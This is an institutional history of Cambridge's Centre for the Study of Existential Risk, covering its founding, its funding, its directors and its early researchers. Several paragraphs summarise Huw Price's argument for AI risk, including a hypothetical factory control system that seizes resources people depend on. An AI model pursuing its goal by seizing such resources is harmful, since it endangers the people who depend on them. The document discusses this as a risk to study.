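# The founding and institutional history of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

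## How a philosopher, an astronomer and an entrepreneur came to start the centre

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats that could end humanity or bring down civilisation. Three people founded it in 2012: the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had made his money from the calling service Skype. As of late 2026, CSER is part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in November 2023. It shares the institute with two centres that work on artificial intelligence (AI), the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the institute's *About* page. The institute's page *Professor S. M. Amadae* lists Amadae as CSER's director. CSER's *About us* page lists its subjects as biological risks, environmental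 risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation might not recover, such as a nuclear war whose survivors could never rebuild. "Global catastrophic risk" is the wider term for threats that could do severe harm across the world, whether or not they threaten extinction. It includes a pandemic that killed tens of millions, which would not be existential. In an interview with the journalist Richard Sergay, Price gave a reason for separating the two that he took from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Most people see little difference between a disease that kills 98 percent of humanity and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference was enormous, because the deaths of the last two percent also remove every later generation, possibly many billions of people.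 Price added that nobody should police the boundary in daily work, since the research questions on either side of it are nearly the same.

The founders at first used the term more narrowly. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the *New York Times*, confined it to catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", meaning those that come from human technology. He knew that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could also wipe people out, but he thought that scientists already understood those hazards comparatively well and that they were arguably minor next to what technology might do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, told Sergay that the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs struck about 65 million years ago and that the last eruption that came close to finishing off humans was some 70,000 years ago. Human power over the planet, by contrast,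 is growing now, and there is no long record from which to judge it. The narrow definition was a sensible way to divide up the work, but it was never very strict (extreme climate change was on the list from early on), and the centre's subjects later widened.

### Three people with different worries

Tallinn, who had a background in physics, helped to found Skype in 2003 and sold his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005. He came to the subject in 2007, when he had little to do and found an online essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who predicted that AI more capable than people would end human civilisation. According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Popular Science's 2018 profile of Tallinn, he wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's thousand or so articles and posts, arranged them by date on his phone, and spent most of a year reading them. He then wrote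 to Yudkowsky, talked with him for four hours in a California café, and gave $5,000 to the small institute where Yudkowsky worked.

AI was always Tallinn's first concern. CSER's researchers also study climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons, but he told Popular Science that these were "really just gateway drugs" that would attract people who already believed in those threats and then get them interested in AI, which they didn't see as a threat.

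Rees had reached the same concern earlier and by a different route. He was Astronomer Royal, a former president of the Royal Society (Britain's national academy of science), and until 2012 the Master of Trinity College, Cambridge. In 2003 he had published *Our Final Century*, a book arguing that new technology had put human survival in far more danger than most people realised. He focused mostly on biotechnology, and warned that an engineered pathogen might be released "by error or by terror". But he told Sophie Hebden, a science writer, that the founders wanted more technology, better directed. In *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, Hebden (2015) credits his influence for how quickly CSER took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering alongside AI.

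Price had no such cause of his own. As a boy he had wanted to be an astronomer. He studied mathematics in Australia and then at Oxford, and moved to philosophy for his doctorate at Cambridge, where he enjoyed listening to Rees. From 2002 he ran the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney, according to his profile on the CSER website. In the essay he described himself as "a kind of catalyst" between two activists and their circles. Talking to Sergay some years later, he called himself an "enabler" and the work "academic engineering", because he was not a specialist in AI or any of the other sciences involved, but helped to build the community that such a problem needs.

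Price's contribution is the easiest of the three to undervalue. Rees had been warning the public since 2003 and Tallinn was already giving talks and money, but their efforts had not produced a centre at Cambridge.

### From the taxi to Trinity

In late August 2011 Tallinn spoke at a conference in Copenhagen held by FQXi, an organisation that funds research on the foundations of physics. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder was in the audience and described the talk the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn told the audience that people would undoubtedly build an AI superior to humans in the near future, that it might wipe humans out, and that he wished more people would think about it. Hossenfelder's response was friendly by the standards of the time, but she thought such a machine was much further off than he did. She also didn't see why an intelligent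 species would destroy life without a reason, and she admitted that she was not taking the matter very seriously.

Price was also at the conference, and he happened to share a taxi with Tallinn to the conference dinner. Price later told Hebden that he thought he had better talk to a founder of Skype, so he asked what Tallinn did these days. Tallinn said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to worry about AI. He added that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer.

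That is how Price told it in the essay. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the project, in November 2012, he remembered Tallinn saying that he felt *more* likely to die through AI than from cancer or heart disease, but only "in his pessimistic moments". Each of those diseases accounts for roughly a fifth to a quarter of deaths in rich countries, and Tallinn was 39, so either version implied a substantial chance that AI would become deadly within the forty or fifty years he could expect to live. Price reported no calculation behind the remark. He was impressed that it came from a down-to-earth man in the software business, and that Tallinn was trying to do something about the danger.

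The two met privately soon afterwards. Price was then on his way to Cambridge to become Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. Russell had spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons, and *A Fair Go*, the University of Cambridge's retirement profile of Price, records that Price admires this campaigning more than anything else Russell did. Trinity, the college Rees headed, had been one of the main donors to the chair.

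In Cambridge, Price spoke to Rees, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture so that all three could meet. Hebden writes that they agreed to set up the centre at that meeting. Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to shake his hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with their distant grandchildren. A website followed in June 2012. CSER gives 2012 as its founding year, but CSER (2021) marked the tenth anniversary in December 2021, counting from the taxi ride in 2011.

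The taxi ride was luck, but much of the rest came about because Price already knew Rees and happened to be moving to Rees's university.

### Price's case in the *New York Times*

Price and Tallinn first tried to explain the worry to the public in August 2012. Their article, CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), compares AI to a suspicious package and quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who, when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, replied "Yes, but only briefly". Vinge meant that machines that reached the human level could very quickly go far past it. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, had described the same process in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", in which machines take over improving machines.

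The essay of 27 January 2013 is the fuller statement, and its argument has less to do with explosions than one might expect. It rests on three propositions:

1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are contingent. They are products of biological constraints and accidents.
2. That intelligence is all the same essential to us. It is more or less who we are, and it accounts for our success.
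3. Technology is likely to give us the means to bypass the biological constraints, either by altering our own minds or by building machines with comparable capabilities.

For the first, Price treats the brain as a solution to an engineering problem with very tight limits, which nobody designing a thinking machine from scratch would accept. The brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on a modest supply of calories, survive being carried around in a dangerous world, and be reachable by mutation and selection from what came before.

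The second proposition is that human intelligence has stayed about the same for many thousands of years. Price compares it to a mountain, Mount Fuji, on which people have lived for hundreds of generations. Its height lets humans dominate the surrounding landscape, and its particular shape is bound up with their sense of what they are. The third proposition is that engineers may soon be able to reshape the mountain or raise higher ones beside it. If that happens, the one constant in human history will start to change. Price says it isn't even clear who "we" would be by then: humans living among superior machines, humans with extended minds, or something that merely thinks of itself as our descendant.

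He knew that readers would dispute the third proposition, and he sorted their objections by type. Some people said that AI had a poor record, some that minds differ fundamentally from computers, and others that the claim has no clear meaning because nobody knows what intelligence is.

Price gave the last group what he called a pragmatist's answer, which was to set aside what intelligence is and look at what it does. Crudely, humans differ from other species in being much better at controlling their environment, and he asked whether machines could become better still. The question makes sense without the word "intelligence", and Price thought it no use to quibble about "control" instead, since machines already control things such as cars. On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, the reader who posted *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* recognised the forum's own technique of "tabooing"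 a disputed word to make people say what they mean without it. That reader found nothing new in the essay but was glad to see the subject reach a wider public.

The same answer applies to the supposed gulf between minds and computers. A computer would not need to write philosophy or appreciate the sublime to take control of resources that people depend on. Price's example is an automated factory with the simple goal of making furniture, whose control system works out that it could make far more by seizing those resources.

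Price then gave two more direct replies. The first, the "blow to the head", is that evolution has already produced human intelligence, mostly with the material inside our skulls, where scientists can study it. Anyone who understands how that works knows, at least in principle, how to do it artificially. In the second, the "blow from below", he challenged doubters to say which animal's intelligence AI could match, perhaps a fish's or an early mammal's, and then what the next animal up can do that no machine possibly could, which Price himself had no idea how to answer.

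### What the argument leaves to a bet

The first proposition looks secure and useful. If birth canals and food supplies limit the brain, there is no particular reason to expect machines to stall at the human level. The blow to the head is also sound as an argument about what is possible. But Price almost immediately concedes two possibilities that would keep machines from passing the human level. Biology might already have reached a maximum, or working out how the brain does it might be beyond us for the foreseeable future. He responds to both by asking whether you would bet your grandchildren on it. This shifts the argument from what is true to what is prudent, and gives no evidence against either possibility.

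This argument works only against someone who thinks that a machine could *never* do some particular thing. Many of those who pointed to AI's record made the weaker claim that the job was very hard and would take a very long time. They could accept that every step was possible and still deny that anyone was about to complete them all. Only events could answer that claim, and they now have. In September 2026, mathematicians were expressing "extreme concern" over the pace of AI development, as Times Higher Education reported in *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026).

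The three propositions show that powerful machines would change things, but not that the change would be bad or that humans would die. Hossenfelder doubted that it would go badly, because she expected really intelligent machines to see the value of life. The furniture factory example partly answers her, but Price had given a better answer in the University of Cambridge's announcement. He pointed out that gorillas are dying out because people arrange the environment to suit themselves, not because people are hostile to gorillas. Machines could likewise harm humans through indifference alone. Price did not claim to know whether machines would be indifferent. He said only that he saw no compelling grounds for confidence that humans would come through the change in reasonable shape.

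This puts the burden of proof on the optimist, which seems fair, up to a point, when extinction is at stake. But one can make the same demand about any of the many disasters that nobody can rule out. Choosing among them requires at least a rough probability, and the essay doesn't give one. Price did give a figure later, in the interview with Sergay. He called the existential risk over a century from synthetic biology, and likewise that from AI, "certainly non negligible", and guessed that each was between zero and 10 percent. He added that he was a philosopher and had got most of this from talking to people who knew more. A range that starts at zero doesn't quite fit with "non negligible", though it honestly reflects how little there was to go on.

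Price was also less pessimistic than Tallinn. Tallinn's estimate, that he was as likely to die through AI as of cancer, is well above most of Price's range, even allowing that one figure is about a single man's death and the other about the fate of civilisation. In the essay, Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi, though he noted that Tallinn wasn't always that pessimistic. The disagreement did not undermine Price's case for the centre, which needed only a real possibility of disaster and a lack of good grounds for dismissing it.

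Price ended the essay by comparing worry about catastrophic risk to wearing a seat belt, an analogy he took from Tallinn. Wearing a belt makes sense even if an accident is unlikely, and even though belts occasionally make things worse. Price added that people skip the belt for poor reasons, such as optimism, a sense that caution isn't cool or, among the English, fear of hurting the driver's feelings. He thought catastrophic risk had the same image problem, and he asked readers to remember that all the children are in the back seat.

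The seat belt argument is a good defence of precaution under uncertainty, but a weaker defence of a research centre. A seat belt is cheap, and engineers have tested it in many crashes, whereas in 2013 nobody could say whether a group of academics in Cambridge would make a dangerous technology any safer. Price's own promise was modest. He hoped that many gifted people, working together, could "shift some probability from the bad side to the good".

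The people who shared his concern disagreed about where the danger lay. In the essay he mentions a Cambridge zoologist who feared designer bacteria most and found the AI risk comparatively far-fetched, though he admitted he was no expert. A research centre could include both the zoologist and Tallinn and try to find out who was right, without having to pick a side as a campaign would.

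## Finding money and a home in the university

The founders announced the centre well before it existed in any practical sense. According to the university's release of 25 November 2012, which survives in copies such as Cambridge Network's *Humanity’s last invention and our uncertain future*, the three had "come together to propose a new centre at Cambridge". They had a name, a website, a list of advisers and a prospectus in preparation, but no premises, research staff or long-term funding.

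The founders announced the centre before finding the money for it, whereas universities usually do the reverse. They had mainly their own standing and Cambridge's to offer. In a later appeal to donors, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, the university described the goal as steering "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and of its scientific reputation, towards the safe use of new technology. The subject had no department of its own and very few specialists to show a funder, so it made some sense to use the reputation early. By August 2013 the advisory board included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the statistician David Spiegelhalter, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers.

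The drawback was that people who had read about the launch expected a centre. Supporters soon began asking what had happened since, and for most of a year the answer was that the founders were writing grant applications. A research team arrived nearly three years after the announcement.

### A host, a gift and a very large application

After the announcement, Price contacted the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had led since 2005 and which already worked on the same questions. Price suggested that they apply together for academic grants to pay for CSER's first research programmes and for joint work by the two groups. Although the two centres could have competed for scarce money, FHI gave the highest priority to establishing CSER and provided a good deal of help, much of it from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a member of its staff.

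They sent their first application to the European Research Council, the European Union's main funder of basic research, in January 2013, barely two months after the announcement. Price, Rees and Bostrom led the bid, titled "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who works on sustainability and on what the living owe to later generations. The grant would have paid for a sizeable five-year programme. By August the bid had passed two rounds of assessment, and the final decision was due at the end of the year. If it succeeded, Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to be hiring a full research team the next spring.

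In 2013 Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host CSER and give it logistical support. CSER's founders were worried about engineered pathogens and machine intelligence, but Price's own chair was in the humanities. CRASSH also already brought disciplines together, so the founders did not have to persuade a single department to take them in. A second Cambridge body, the Centre for Science and Policy, offered to help with contacts in government.

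Tallinn paid for all this with seed funding, a first gift that covers the cost of setting up an organisation before it has research grants. It funded a lecture series, workshops, public outreach and staff time for writing applications and raising funds. It also bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI so that he could manage CSER for the next six to twelve months. FHI used that money to hire part-time staff, who took over some of his Oxford work and helped with some of the Cambridge work. The arrangement gave CSER an experienced manager at once, without a recruitment round or leaving FHI short-handed.

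It is not clear how much Tallinn gave. The university's appeal called it "a generous donation" without giving a figure, and CSER gave none when it thanked later donors for adding to it. It is therefore also unclear how long the centre could have lasted on the gift alone. Apart from the lectures and workshops, the gift mostly paid people to look for more money.

That search went badly at first. The European Research Council rejected the bid in the final round, although CSER reported that it had been "highly ranked". An application to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council in the autumn of 2013 also received good marks but no grant. The applicants had always thought the European bid a long shot, since they were asking for a lot of money for work outside the traditional academic disciplines. Their own explanation is plausible, because an application for "a new science" has to convince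 a panel both that the science should exist and that the applicants can do it. But many well-reviewed bids in established fields fail too.

Two more private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, kept the work going. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good. Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and had earlier worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. CSER said their gifts would support a second year of workshops, lectures, publicity, network-building and grant-writing. The gifts did not pay for a research programme.

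### Why the founding date varies

The University of Cambridge has given at least two dates for the start of CSER. The centre was "founded in November 2012" according to the university's *Existential Risk*, a case study submitted to the national assessment of research in 2021, and "was established in 2015" according to its *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), an advertisement for a new director. Both dates are defensible because the centre came into being in stages.

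| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2011 | Price and Tallinn share the taxi in Copenhagen |
| November 2012 | The university announces the proposal |
| 2013 | CRASSH becomes host, and Tallinn's gift pays for the first activities |
| April 2015 | Ó hÉigeartaigh joins Cambridge's own payroll |
| September 2015 | Shahar Avin, a researcher, joins |
| October 2015 | The first large research grant begins |

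The payroll dates come from the case study, in which the university had to list when it had employed each contributor. They explain the advertisement fairly well. Before April 2015 the man who ran CSER day to day was not a Cambridge employee, and before that autumn CSER had no research programme of its own. 2012 is the right starting date for measuring how long such a centre takes to build, but 2015 is fairer for comparing its publications with its age.

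### The grants that made it a research centre

Research funding finally came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private foundation that spends part of the fortune of the investor John Templeton. It awarded $2,744,668 for three years from 1 October 2015, with Price as director. According to the foundation's project page, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the researchers were to begin with a rough model of what studying and managing such risks would require, put parts of it into practice, and revise it as they learned from successes and failures. The project was to produce scientific papers, practical results such as better procedures for reducing the risks, and a larger community of people working on them. In effect, the grant was for creating a new field, which the European bid had also sought money to do.

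A second Templeton grant, with Rees as director, provided $1,606,435 from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2022, according to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk*. The subject broadened from technology that might wipe out the species to "global risks" such as pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI. The new project was to develop tools for forecasting how such risks interact, propose policies, and widen the circle of people who would use the results. The foundation described the first project as a "pilot" for the second, although the first grant was much larger. Templeton's support fell from about $915,000 to about $535,000 a year.

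There was also a fourteen-month gap between the grants. The centre stayed open, and most of the researchers in the university's case study worked throughout the gap, so other money must have funded them. Still, a centre that depends on three-year grants has to start looking for the next one soon after hiring people with the last.

Some of the other money was for AI alone. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity that Tallinn had also co-founded, gave CSER and FHI a joint grant of £1 million for technical and policy research on machine intelligence. The money came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grant-maker, according to CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long term impact*. The grant paid for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy, newly funded in late 2015, under Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh. In July 2023 the institute recommended a further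 $1 million for CSER as a whole, according to its *University of Cambridge* (2023). Its earlier support had already made it possible to fund a director's post.

Tallinn kept giving, partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which arranges for independent assessors to recommend grants to a few wealthy donors. The fund lists grants to CSER of $40,000 and $50,000 in the second half of 2019 and $145,000 in the first round of 2021. The 2021 grant is in Tallinn's name. The two 2019 grants came from the fund's own account, which had started that year with about $2 million, also originally from Tallinn's donations. Another $57,000 went in 2020 and 2021 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity, for its collaboration with CSER.

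These sums are small next to Templeton's, and the list includes no grants to CSER as a whole after 2021. It does include grants from Tallinn for AI research elsewhere in the university. In the round that brought CSER $145,000, the Cambridge research group of David Krueger, who works on machine learning, received $1 million. In 2024, Cambridge's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs, received $280,000. These grants fit Tallinn's old view that AI mattered most, though the list may be incomplete because he may also have given to CSER outside the fund.

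### What it meant to depend on a few donors

CSER did not become an AI institute, despite Tallinn's funding and strong opinions. One likely reason is that the largest early grant came from another source and covered technological risk in general, and the next grant from that source was broader still. Having two or three big donors with different interests protected the centre's breadth better than a single donor would have.

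The centre was still not secure. A good part of the money described above came from Tallinn and two organisations he had helped to start, so several sources could have ended at once if he and his circle had lost interest. Nearly all of the money also had an end date. In October 2024, twelve years after the centre was announced, the University of Cambridge advertised for a new director whose tasks still included leading the effort "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University". The post itself was initially for one year.

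Soon afterwards, Carl Feinberg, an American friend of Rees who had made his fortune developing software for global markets, gave several million dollars to endow a Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk at CSER. The university invests the endowment and pays for the post out of the returns, so the post can continue indefinitely. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees called the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". The talks began under one director and ended under the next, and involved fundraisers in both Cambridge and New York.

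The description "a step" seems about right, because one permanent professor makes it harder for a university to let a centre lapse, but the researchers around that professor still need grants. S. M. Amadae, the director, hoped the gift would help raise more money on the same scale.

Public money also seemed to be getting easier to find. A British research council had liked CSER's application but declined to fund it. Ten years later, in November 2023, the British government announced £10 million for research on the effects of extreme risks and on how to reduce and prepare for them, as CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) reported. That money was not for CSER in particular.

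### The AI centre breaks away

On 3 December 2015, two months into CSER's first Templeton grant, Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, had awarded £10 million for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), the proposal had been "developed at CSER and CRASSH", but the new centre would be separate from CSER and collaborate with it. CFI opened in 2016, with Price as its director. In a note for the Future of Life Institute, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote that the grant was worth just over $15 million over ten years and that the centre would have partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The grant was more than five times the size of the first Templeton award and was to last more than three times as long.

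The trust had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", and the money went to a new centre rather than to CSER because the plan covered the opportunities of AI as well as its dangers. In the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the new centre would build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI but place those risks in a broader context, including different kinds of intelligence, responsible development, and autonomous weapons and drones. Much of this has nothing to do with extinction, so it would have fitted awkwardly in a centre with "existential risk" in its name. Price gave part of the credit to CRASSH, saying that such an ambitious proposal across four universities could not have been achieved without its "vision and expertise".

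The split hurt CSER in some ways, though the harm is hard to measure. AI had brought Tallinn and Price together, and it now had a separate, better-funded centre led by Price, who was also directing the Templeton project. But CSER kept its own AI researchers, and the new centre left it freer to develop biological and environmental work that no one else at Cambridge was doing under the heading of existential risk.

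### From CRASSH to a larger institute

CRASSH stopped hosting CSER at some point, but exactly when and how is unclear. CRASSH's staff page *Haydn Belfield* lists Belfield as the academic project administrator for CSER from January 2017 to June 2018. He kept working at CSER after that, so the hosting may have ended in June 2018. This is only a guess from one page, and Belfield may just have changed roles.

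The later move is much better documented. On 21 November 2023 the university launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) and placed CSER in it alongside CFI and the newer Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which builds AI systems as well as studying them. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, so CSER is still formally on that side of the university. The philosopher Stephen Cave became the institute's first director.

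The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* argues for combining the three because getting the benefits of new technology without the worst of the harm takes history, politics, psychology and ethics as well as an understanding of the machines. Anna Korhonen, who directed the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, wanted the people developing AI and the people studying its consequences to work together. Cave warned that without research on where AI was heading, regulators might regulate technology that was already obsolete.

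These are good reasons for putting two AI centres together, but they apply less well to CSER, whose researchers also study volcanoes and nuclear war. In its story, the university addressed this by mentioning their work on how eruptions could affect global communications. In practice, CSER gained a place in the structure, and its director now sits on the institute's management board with the heads of the other centres. In 2013 it had been a project that another centre agreed to look after. The move also put CSER in the same part of the university's administration as the AI centre it had spun off seven years earlier.

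FHI, which had lent CSER its first manager, closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years. Its relationship with its administrative home, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, had failed. In the farewell notice on its website, FHI blamed the faculty, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The faculty may have seen it differently, but it would have had little reason to freeze fundraising at an institute that had run out of donors, so a lack of money was probably not the main trouble. CSER, by contrast, had spent its first years worrying about grants, while its host seems to have caused it few problems.

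## Choosing directors and building a staff

For its first ten years CSER had no professor whose main job was running it. Price was academic director, but he also held the Bertrand Russell chair and directed the first Templeton grant and, from 2016, CFI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and later Catherine Rhodes, both researchers, handled the everyday management. CSER first recruited a professor from outside Cambridge as its director in 2023, and he stayed for about eighteen months.

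| Dates | Leader | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2019 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Manager, then executive director |
| At some point in 2015–2018, perhaps longer | Huw Price | Academic director |
| 2019 to 2021 | Catherine Rhodes | Executive director |
| After Rhodes, until July 2023 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Interim director |
| July 2023 to about January 2025 | Matthew Connelly | Director |
| From March 2025 | S. M. Amadae | Director |

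Rhodes's dates come from her CSER staff profile, *Catherine Rhodes*, which also records three earlier years as an academic project manager. Ó hÉigeartaigh had the title of executive director by autumn 2018, according to a magazine interview, Vision's *Artificial Intelligence*. Price's dates are the least certain. An undated Berggruen Institute profile, *Huw Price*, describes him as academic director during the first Templeton project, which ran from 2015 to 2018. It is unclear when he took or gave up the title.

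CSER also had a chair, at least in name. In its 2021 case study, the University of Cambridge called Partha Dasgupta "Chair of CSER" but did not explain what the chair did. It gave his job as emeritus professor of economics, a title he had held since 2010. He had helped to lead the failed European bid and organised a workshop on climate change at the Vatican. So he probably gave CSER advice and standing, and left the management to others. By Connelly's time he was not on the advisory board, and nobody on it had the title of chair.

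### Professors with other jobs

The second Templeton grant illustrates how CSER divided the work. Rees directed the project, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation said a research team at CSER would lead it. In January 2020 CSER gave Rees a part-time research assistant, Catherine Richards, an engineer who was finishing her doctorate. Part of her job was to help Rees use his expertise and contacts for the centre's benefit.

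This was a sensible way to use famous people who had little time. A funder could name a Cambridge professor on a large grant without CSER first having to create a chair for him. Rees's friendships also brought CSER a lot of money, since Carl Feinberg came to the centre through him.

Some of this took time from the managers' own research. Rhodes specialised in the international rules on biotechnology, had a doctorate connected to the treaty that bans biological weapons, and also held a research post at a biosecurity initiative at St Catharine's College. Neither manager had a professor's standing, which probably mattered in dealings with the rest of the university. Few people could do the job, and after Rhodes, CSER went back to Ó hÉigeartaigh.

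It is harder to say what CSER lost by having only part of Price's attention. The centre won its first big grant and hired its first researchers while he was doing several jobs, so the arrangement clearly worked for a while. But it suited a temporary project better than a permanent centre, which needs somebody senior to argue for it every year.

### Connelly's five-year post

Matthew Connelly, a professor of international and global history at Columbia University in New York, was supposed to be that person. He had co-directed a social science research centre at Columbia for seven years. From 2009 to 2013 he had also run a research programme on how dangers such as pandemics, climate change and nuclear war had threatened the planet in the past and might do so again. CSER (2023) announced his appointment in May, and he started in July.

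He had also worked with a team at the US Department of Homeland Security that forecast long-range threats to critical infrastructure, and had advised Senate committees. Rees expected him to offer "a major stimulus" to the centre's work.

A historian was a slightly surprising choice for a centre mostly concerned with the future, but there was a good argument for this one. The director of a centre that warns of catastrophes should probably know how an earlier warning went wrong, and he had written about one. His book *Fatal Misconception* (2008) is a critical account of the movement to stop the "population explosion". Experts had warned of mass famine, but fertility rates fell instead.

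Funding from the Future of Life Institute over the previous year had let CSER offer the director a full five-year position. The institute wrote that CSER could not have recruited someone of this calibre without this funding. The institute did not restrict its $1 million grant of July 2023 to the post, so the grant may also have paid for other things.

During Connelly's term, the university put CSER into ITH, CSER began hiring teachers for a master's degree, and Connelly and Rees opened the talks with Feinberg. Connelly then accepted an offer from Columbia to become Vice Dean for AI Initiatives, but kept his seat on CSER's advisory board. Columbia University's *Columbia AI Cross-School Working Group* lists him under the new title and as a professor of history.

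He had served about a year and a half of the five. Nothing suggests that he fell out with anyone at Cambridge, and he may simply have had a better offer from his old university. But the post had always carried the risk of an early departure, because five years, though long for a grant, is short for an established professor who has to think about what comes afterwards. A centre that can offer only a fixed term will tend to attract people who have somewhere else to go, and some of them will leave before the term ends.

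### A one-year post and a new degree

The replacement post was much weaker. The University of Cambridge wanted someone to start on 13 January 2025, initially for one year, either full-time or part-time, and would accept a candidate on secondment from another employer. Despite the short initial term, it asked for an international research reputation, a record of raising money and "visionary leadership".

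According to the advertisement, the year would give CSER time to argue for making the post permanent, but that would depend on the success of its new master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. CSER had planned to admit the first students in October 2025, so anyone who started the job in January would have worked for most of the first year before the course had any students.

The university did not say why the degree mattered so much, but fees are the likely reason. Students pay them every year, whereas grants run out, and a university that has admitted students has to keep people to teach them. A degree also makes a research centre look more like an ordinary department. But the director's post came to depend on demand for a new course in an unfamiliar subject, which has little to do with the quality of CSER's research.

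S. M. Amadae became director in March 2025, two months later than the university had hoped. It is not clear who ran the centre between Connelly's departure and Amadae's arrival, though Jess Bland was deputy director and had handled enquiries about the vacancy.

Amadae is a political scientist who works on nuclear war, on climate change as a problem of collective action, and on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. CSER already knew her. She was one of its research affiliates, and she had written with Shahar Avin, one of its first researchers, about machine learning and nuclear weapons. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, she had directed an international master's programme at the University of Helsinki since 2021 and had co-led a European research project worth €2.75 million. If the job depended on making a master's degree succeed,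 this was about as relevant a background as CSER could have found. She also had a tenured post at Helsinki, which would fit a secondment. (The same page gives her the additional title of Professor of International and Global History. That was Connelly's field, so it may be a leftover from his time.)

Amadae has remained director beyond the first year. A university article of 5 May 2026 about an open course on nuclear weapons still called her the centre's "new Director" (University of Cambridge, *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*), and the institute's current staff page lists her as director. There is no clear evidence that the post has become permanent.

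It is also unclear what happened to the Future of Life Institute's money. The money had supported a position for CSER's next director, and Connelly left with about three and a half years of that position remaining. The rest may have gone towards Amadae's salary. But if CSER still had that much money for a director, it is hard to see why the university advertised a term of only one year. Perhaps the money came with conditions, or CSER had already spent part of it on something else.

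The talks with Feinberg ended better, and he gave the money for the professorship to the university's fundraising organisation in the United States, according to Cambridge in America's *An Investment in Civilization*. He was worried about fairly concrete disasters, such as a flood or a solar flare that knocks out a region's electricity. He asked for the chair to be named after Rees, according to the University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation*.

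Neither account names a professor or connects the chair with the directorship, although CSER could not offer Connelly a permanent chair. A future director who also held the chair would have a lasting reason to stay. If someone else holds it, CSER gains a senior researcher but still has to find money for a director.

### The first researchers

CSER's early researchers were mostly philosophers, at least in the university's telling. The case study lists five people who joined between September 2015 and January 2017:

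- Shahar Avin, September 2015, who later worked largely on AI and built a role-playing exercise about its development
- Catherine Rhodes, January 2016, on the governance of biotechnology
- Simon Beard, now SJ Beard, April 2016, a philosopher who works on obligations to future generations
- Adrian Currie, June 2016, a philosopher of science
- Haydn Belfield, January 2017, who combined research with project administration

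The university submitted this case study under philosophy, so it had reason to stress the philosophers. But the emphasis also made sense because the subject was new, and somebody had to define the field and work out how to study events that have never happened. Currie argued that research on existential risk needs an unusual kind of creativity, and that most sciences reward their members in ways that discourage it. He left in August 2018, after a little over two years.

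The next group of hires was more varied. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) lists four, three of them paid for by the second Templeton grant. One was Richards, and another was Lara Mani, a geoscientist who had developed video games to teach people in the Eastern Caribbean about volcanoes. Her job was to find out which ways of communicating global risk work. CSER hired Clarissa Rios Rojas, who had a doctorate in molecular biology and had worked at a security policy centre in Geneva, to work on public policy. The fourth, the computer scientist John Burden, joined a separate project on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

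Luke Kemp was already at CSER by then. In October 2019 he led a workshop at which experts identified emerging issues in biological engineering, and he was also building a database called "Rise and Fall". CSER was also recruiting for up to four more research posts. This time it did not specify a field, and applicants could bring in a new area of work. The grant that funded those posts ran only until August 2024.

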